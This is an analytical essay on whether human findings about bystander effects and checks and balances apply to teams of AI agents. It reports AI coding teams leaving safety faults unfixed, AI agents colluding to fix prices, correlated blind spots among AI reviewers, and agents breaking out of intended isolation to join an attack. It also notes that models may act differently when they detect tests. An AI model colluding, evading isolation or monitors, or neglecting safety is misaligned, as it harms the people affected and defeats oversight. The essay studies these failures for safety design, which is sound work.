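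Even the 84% figure doesn't mean that diffusion of responsibility caused 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the type of team but not whether agents tested or fixed anything. Suppose the manager in some runs stresses patient safety. The coders may then both build more cautious parts and be readier to fix problems, and the analysis will count some of the benefit of the caution as a benefit of the fixing. The model that read the transcripts was also given information about how well each program had performed. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but the information that a program had missed most of its patients could still have influenced what it counted as an attempt to fix the program.

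### Why the papers' trends across models differ

The two papers' results seem to conflict on whether better models make better team members. Shen and colleagues found that the gap nearly closed in two of three settings when they replaced Opus 4.1 with a newer model, but Srinivasan and colleagues found the largest sepsis gap in their most capable model.

But Opus 4.1 is the only model in both papers. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test Opus 4.5, and Shen and colleagues tested none of the models with very large sepsis gaps. The gap could have shrunk in one new model and grown again in the next.

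The teams also differed. Shen and colleagues' coders needed another coder's approval for their work, whereas the ordinary teams in the later paper had no review. Opus 4.1's sepsis gap was about 15 points in the first paper and 5 in the second. The papers scored the programs slightly differently, but the comparison suggests the set-up can change the gap considerably even with the same model.

There is no clear trend within the later paper either. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in the news task, where its gap was 3 points and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a developer can't predict how safely a team will behave from how capable its model is, how the model behaves alone, or how the same team did on another task.

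### Diffusion of responsibility or obedience

A coding agent that ignores a safety problem outside its part of the program may be following instructions, even though it resembles a bystander who leaves an emergency to others. Its manager told it to build one part, and fixing another coder's work goes beyond that. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that freely exceeds its instructions can also do harm.

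In the seizure experiment, no one was assigned to ignore the victim. Some students worried about spoiling the experiment by leaving the intercom, but they would have worried about this however many people were listening, so it can't explain why reporting fell from 85% to 31%. In the AI experiments, by contrast, an agent that joins a team gains colleagues and a narrower task at the same time.

The reasons Darley and Latané gave do not apply equally well to AI agents. A coder in these experiments faces no blame afterwards, so shared blame cannot explain its inaction. It can assume that another agent is dealing with the problem, which is often correct when the work is divided. It might also have learned to leave problems to others from human accounts of projects in which everyone did so.

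Researchers could separate the effect of colleagues from the effect of a narrow task by testing all four combinations:

| | Works alone | Has colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the whole program | The single agent in both papers | Several agents that each receive the full task |
| Responsible for one part | One agent that adds a part to an otherwise finished program | The coders in both papers |

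If having colleagues causes the failure, we would expect agents with the full task to check the program less often when others have the same task. If the narrow task causes it, we would expect an agent assigned only one part to ignore harm in the rest of the program even when it works alone.

The evidence is mixed. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow roles, such as financial projections, did not. Both kinds had colleagues, so the difference comes from the role. Giving coders a safety document also improved the sepsis programs by 15 points on average, although it hardly changed how often anyone tested or fixed them. The document probably led the coders to build more cautious parts, as we would expect if they had previously left safety out because their instructions didn't mention it.

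On the other hand, when Srinivasan and colleagues made every coder responsible for safety, they also told the coders to fix any safety problem they saw, whichever part it came from. If the coders had held back only because they lacked permission, this should have closed the gap, but it did not reliably do so. The coders may have put the specific part they had to build ahead of a general instruction about the whole program. The safety lead's success fits both explanations, because the lead is the only coder responsible for the whole program, and checking it is the lead's assigned task.

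*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides better evidence that colleagues matter, because each agent's own task does not get narrower as the group grows. Each agent handled requests from its own researcher and could message the other agents, and they all shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. In groups of four, 66% of agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 took at least one action, compared with 10% in groups of 16. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

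This resembles the seizure experiment, in which each person became less likely to act as the group grew. The result is worse for Sonnet 5, because the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 even though the group was four times as large. But the larger groups also had different jobs and budgets, so group size may not explain the whole drop. An agent might also have held back out of politeness, to leave some of the budget for others, rather than because of diffusion of responsibility.

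The transcript analysis gives a further reason to doubt that the coding teams failed exactly as bystanders do. It recorded whether *any* agent tested the program, so a team of nine had nine chances to do so. If a single agent tests its program 85% of the time, nine independent agents would do worse as a group only if each tested the program less than 19% of the time. Copies of one model don't decide independently, which reduces the benefit of having nine. Even so, the larger groups in the seizure experiment were nearly as likely as a lone bystander to help in the end, while the AI teams often never tested their programs. An instruction to work on only one part could explain this more easily than a mild reluctance in each agent.

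### Failures with more ordinary causes

AI teams can also fail in ways that have little to do with responsibility. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems for running AI teams. After studying 150 of them closely, they identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the design of the system, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the finished work. Human organisations have all three problems, but a list of failures can't show that they have the same causes in AI teams. It also doesn't show that working in a team causes the failures, since a single agent can work from a bad design or check its work badly.

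*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication breakdowns only in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Like inquiries into disasters, it leaves out the successes, so we can't tell from it whether the same breakdowns are less common in discussions that end in a right answer.

In another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, AI assistants handle a shared food order or booking for several people, one of whom makes a special request, such as having only a side dish. A single assistant serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team in which each person had their own assistant. The team sent the request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but the request had reached the text that agent was working from in only 47% to 67%. The cause was mundane, as the agent had often placed the order before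 reading the message.

An observer who saw only the finished order might conclude that the agents had neglected another agent's user. But one person ordering lunch for the office can make the same mistake as the agents by not checking email, and we don't need a theory of groups to explain that.

More communication doesn't always help. In a simulated clinic, each patient had an agent that tried to get an urgent appointment. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of cases when the agents could read shared notes about the patients but not message each other, and in 69.5% when they could do both. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls and a team that could message missed the deadline, at least one agent had collected all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. So the main problem was often that the team failed to act on information it already had.

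### Which parts of the human finding carry over

Some AI teams show an effect in the same direction as human groups. Agents in larger groups were less likely to act in the shared-budget experiment, and ordinary teams checked the sepsis program less often than single agents did. But these results don't establish that putting agents in a team generally makes them less safe, because OpenAI's models had no consistent ethics gap and some Anthropic models had almost none on some tasks.

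The size of the effect in human groups does not predict its size in teams of AI agents. In the seizure experiment, the share of students who reported the emergency fell from 85% to 31%. That 54-point drop is close to Mythos Preview's 59-point gap only by coincidence, since the gap concerns the share of patients a program would treat and could not have been calculated from the student results. The gap also ranged from 1 to 59 points across models, so any single prediction would be useless.

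The human finding does suggest a useful remedy, which is to make one person responsible. First-aid instructors teach people to point at one bystander and ask that person to call an ambulance. Adding a safety lead is similar, and it raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. An independent ethics lead also worked in the consultancy, where teams of Opus 4.1 agents that had one scored higher on ethics than single agents. In the news task, however, the safety lead closed only 1.5 points of a 12.4-point gap.

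Paliskara and colleagues' results suggest why appointing a lead works in one setting and not in another. In the shared-budget experiment, nobody was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead told to rank the jobs by value made groups of four and eight do better than a single agent serving everyone. With the food orders and bookings, they reran cases in which the team had ignored the request, this time allowing only a lead to complete the order. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 47.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% when the cases were rerun unchanged. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%. Someone who diagnosed diffusion of responsibility from the bad outcome alone would have appointed a lead without solving the problem of unread messages.

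## Whether checks and balances carry over to AI systems

Human organisations rely on both safety leads and peer review. In the hospital experiment, a safety lead usually made AI teams safer, but peer review did not reliably do so.

Even when an AI system fails in the same way people do, we need separate evidence that the human remedy will work for it. Suppose a company prevents embezzlement by having one employee request payments and another approve them, an arrangement called *separation of duties*. A thief then needs an accomplice, and the second employee has good reasons to refuse, including the risk of prison. If the company finds that an AI agent has been inventing payments to meet a spending target, it might add a second agent to approve them. But if both agents run on the same model and have the same target, the second may approve whatever the first requests.

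Reassuring analogies have the same weakness. Anyone who expects an AI system to behave as well as an institution is assuming that whatever makes the institution behave well will also work on the AI system.

### The central bank that keeps to its mandate

The US Federal Reserve behaves well only partly because its mandate is short. The seven governors who run it serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). If nobody leaves early, one term ends every two years, so a president fills only two of the seven seats in a four-year term.

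President Trump tested these protections in August 2025 by announcing that he was removing Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay because Trump had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond. PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that on the same day the court let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. Chief Justice Roberts explained that without protection, any misstep by a governor could become a pretext for removal, and knowing this would "surely weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote", according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

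Suppose seven copies of an AI model replaced a central bank's governors and received the same mandate. The copies could vote, but voting would not catch a mistake they all made. Whoever controlled the model could change all seven in one update, without waiting for a term to end or showing cause. A law could forbid this, and courts could enforce it against the people who ran the model. But then the reassurance would come from the law and those people, and the AI system's resemblance to a central bank would add little.

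The Federal Reserve is also a favourable choice of example, since Zimbabwe's central bank printed money for the government until the currency collapsed.

### What human checks rely on

Most human checks rely on some of the following features, and AI systems have few of them by default.

| Feature | How it helps among people | Do AI systems have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Differing interests | An auditor gains nothing from the fraud | Only if developers give them different goals |
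| Personal liability | An executive can go to prison | No, though the people who run them can be liable |
| Reputation | A careless reviewer loses standing | Partly: developers can keep records, but can also copy or replace agents |
| Careers | The threat of dismissal restrains some officials, and job security lets others say no | No: they have no job to lose, but their owner can retrain them |
| Slow action | Others have time to notice and object | No, unless developers build in delays |
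| Independent judgement | A second person notices what the first missed | Partly: different models make many of the same mistakes |

The *separation of powers*, in which a legislature, an executive and courts restrain one another, is based on differing interests. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies this idea, which James Madison built into the American constitution, to the balance between people, states, companies and AI systems. *AgentCity* (2026) applies it among AI agents, with one branch making the rules, another doing the work and a third judging the results. Each branch has different information. For example, the agents doing the work can read their contracts but not the discussions that led to them. People set the rules for evaluating the agents.

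However, neither different roles nor opposed interests guarantee that agents will check each other. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents run competing firms that repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. The firms could earn more by dividing the products between them than by competing. Without any rules against this, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs, and a written ban did not reliably reduce it. When an outside system monitored the market and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to 5 runs in 90.

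So one human remedy, monitoring with penalties, did carry over. The outside system didn't alter the firms' decisions, so the agents must have responded to the penalties or the published rules. But these agents had something to lose because they were pursuing profit. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. This may be one reason fines failed to improve cooperation in four of the nine small models in the public goods games described earlier.

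Who enforces the rules may also matter. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of AI agents whose principles gradually drift. The population stayed aligned for longer when agents enforced norms on each other, but alignment eventually collapsed. The enforcers in that model can drift too, whereas the monitor in the collusion experiment was not part of the market.

### Three reviewers with one blind spot

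Independent judgement matters most for review. Suppose three AI reviewers check a program, and each misses 20% of the faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time, but if they all miss the same faults, 20% will still get through.

| How the reviewers' misses are related | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| Half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot | About 10% |
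| Identical | 20% |

The first figure is 0.2³. In the second row, the blind spot hides 10% of all faults from every reviewer. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining faults, but all three rarely miss the same one, so this adds only 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.1%. Seven more reviewers of the same kind would hardly change the total. If all ten were independent, they would miss only one fault in ten million.

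Researchers usually measure this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if two reviewers' errors are independent and 1 if they always make errors on the same items. In the second row it is about 0.44. If n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much statistical information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three reviewers with a correlation of 0.44, the result is 1.6. Adding more can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 2.3.

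### How often models make the same mistakes

Real models' errors overlap about as much as those of the reviewers in the second row. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

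In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have produced fewer than one such case on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

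Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right about 92% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar measurement for models that check product labels.

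| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between using leading models from one company and from several. Adding five small, weaker models to six leading ones worked better, raising the panel's equivalent number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, however, this mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate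 than that of the three leading models alone, because independent judges are of limited use if they are often wrong.

A panel of models that decides by vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the panel did better than any of its members.

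Human reviewers share blind spots too, as NASA's engineers did, so the question is whether AI reviewers share more of them. Kohli estimates that panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the nine models. That may overstate the human advantage, since the right answers were set by human majority opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though those figures come from earlier research.

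All these studies measured mistakes on questions with accepted answers. They don't show how often two models would both approve a harmful plan that they understood. That correlation could be higher or lower, and developers would have to measure it separately.

### Two proposals for AI institutions

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies separation of duties to a team of agents that writes documents. A Composer drafts the text from a set of sources, and a Corroborator checks the draft's claims against them. A Critic then judges the argument without access to the sources, so it can't excuse a poorly explained claim on the grounds that the sources support it. The Composer revises the draft until the Corroborator finds no unsupported claims and the Critic scores it at least 85 out of 100.

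The team completed 69% of 474 tasks. The Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked because they contained at least one unsupported claim. Rejecting documents at random, half the time, would produce about the same split, so the split alone doesn't support Waites's reading of it as a sign of genuine quality control. Experts would have to check the same documents to find out whether the Corroborator rejected the right ones. In 98 tasks with complete reviews, the Critic's score rose by about 25 points on average from first draft to last. Part of that rise was built into the procedure, which sent drafts back until they scored 85.

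In one case, Waites gave the team an impossible task, which was to write a literature review from search results that contained little more than titles, authors and snippets. The Composer invented themes in its first draft, but by the fourth it refused to invent any and offered alternatives. Waites describes this change as neither instructed nor individually incentivised. Yet the Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication, and the Critic gave the refusal a high score. The agents could also read about institutional design while they worked, because they were helping to write the paper about themselves.

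Waites acknowledges that the study had no control group and used only Claude 4.5 models, and presents the results as grounds for a proper experiment. The results show that such a team can work at low cost, about $0.29 per completed task, but not that separating the roles made the documents more reliable.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) derives seven principles from research on human institutions. They include making authority open to challenge, separating functions that call for different standards, rewarding criticism, and keeping people in charge of the overall goals. Törnberg warns against assuming that these principles will work for AI agents.

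Reputation, for example, may not work as a check on AI agents. People can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities, so a bad reputation may not stay with the agent that earned it. Törnberg would instead hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for their agents. It is safer to infer that liability will influence people and organisations, which already respond to it, than that an agent will care about its reputation.

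Törnberg suggests protecting independent judgement by choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and by recording their opinions before they see each other's. Recording opinions first would stop reviewers from copying each other, but it can't remove a misconception they all learned in training. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that using models from different companies may not remove it either.

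Törnberg proposes experiments but reports no experimental results. Researchers would give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and vary only the rules. For instance, they could compare compulsory with voluntary reviewing, and measure the quality of the work separately from whether the agents kept to their authorised goals. Researchers could not control a comparison of two central banks this closely.

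### Checks that no human institution allows

Supporters of these designs can reply that AI systems lack some human safeguards but allow checks that would be impossible with people.

One such check is an enforced limit on information. A journal can ask reviewers not to find out who wrote an anonymous paper, but it can't stop them from trying. Waites's Critic has no function for opening the sources, so the limit holds whether or not it follows instructions. But such a limit works only if the software enforces it reliably. Törnberg describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which OpenAI intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Limits on information also don't make judgements independent, since two agents that read different documents may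 still share a misconception.

Developers can also test the same agent repeatedly. Before relying on the three reviewers in the earlier example, developers could give them a program with 100 known faults. If the reviewers were independent, about one fault would probably get past all three. With the shared blind spot, about ten would, and the developers could look for a fourth reviewer that catches those ten. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check, using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a panel's votes. An employer can't test an auditor repeatedly in this way, because the auditor would get tired and remember the earlier rounds. But the test covers only the kinds of fault the developers thought to include, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in real work.

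Finally, researchers can examine a model's internals while it works, as they did when they found components that suppress a correct answer after a user objects. In principle, they could use such methods to determine whether an AI reviewer overlooked a fault or noticed it and approved the program anyway. The methods are still too imperfect to rely on alone.

Developers can test each of these checks, and any borrowed remedies, directly on AI systems. Waites proposes comparing the document-writing team with a single agent that does all the work, and with a team whose members are told to keep information separate but are not prevented from sharing it. If the original team caught no more fabrications than the other two, its resemblance to a well-run audit department would be no reason to use it.
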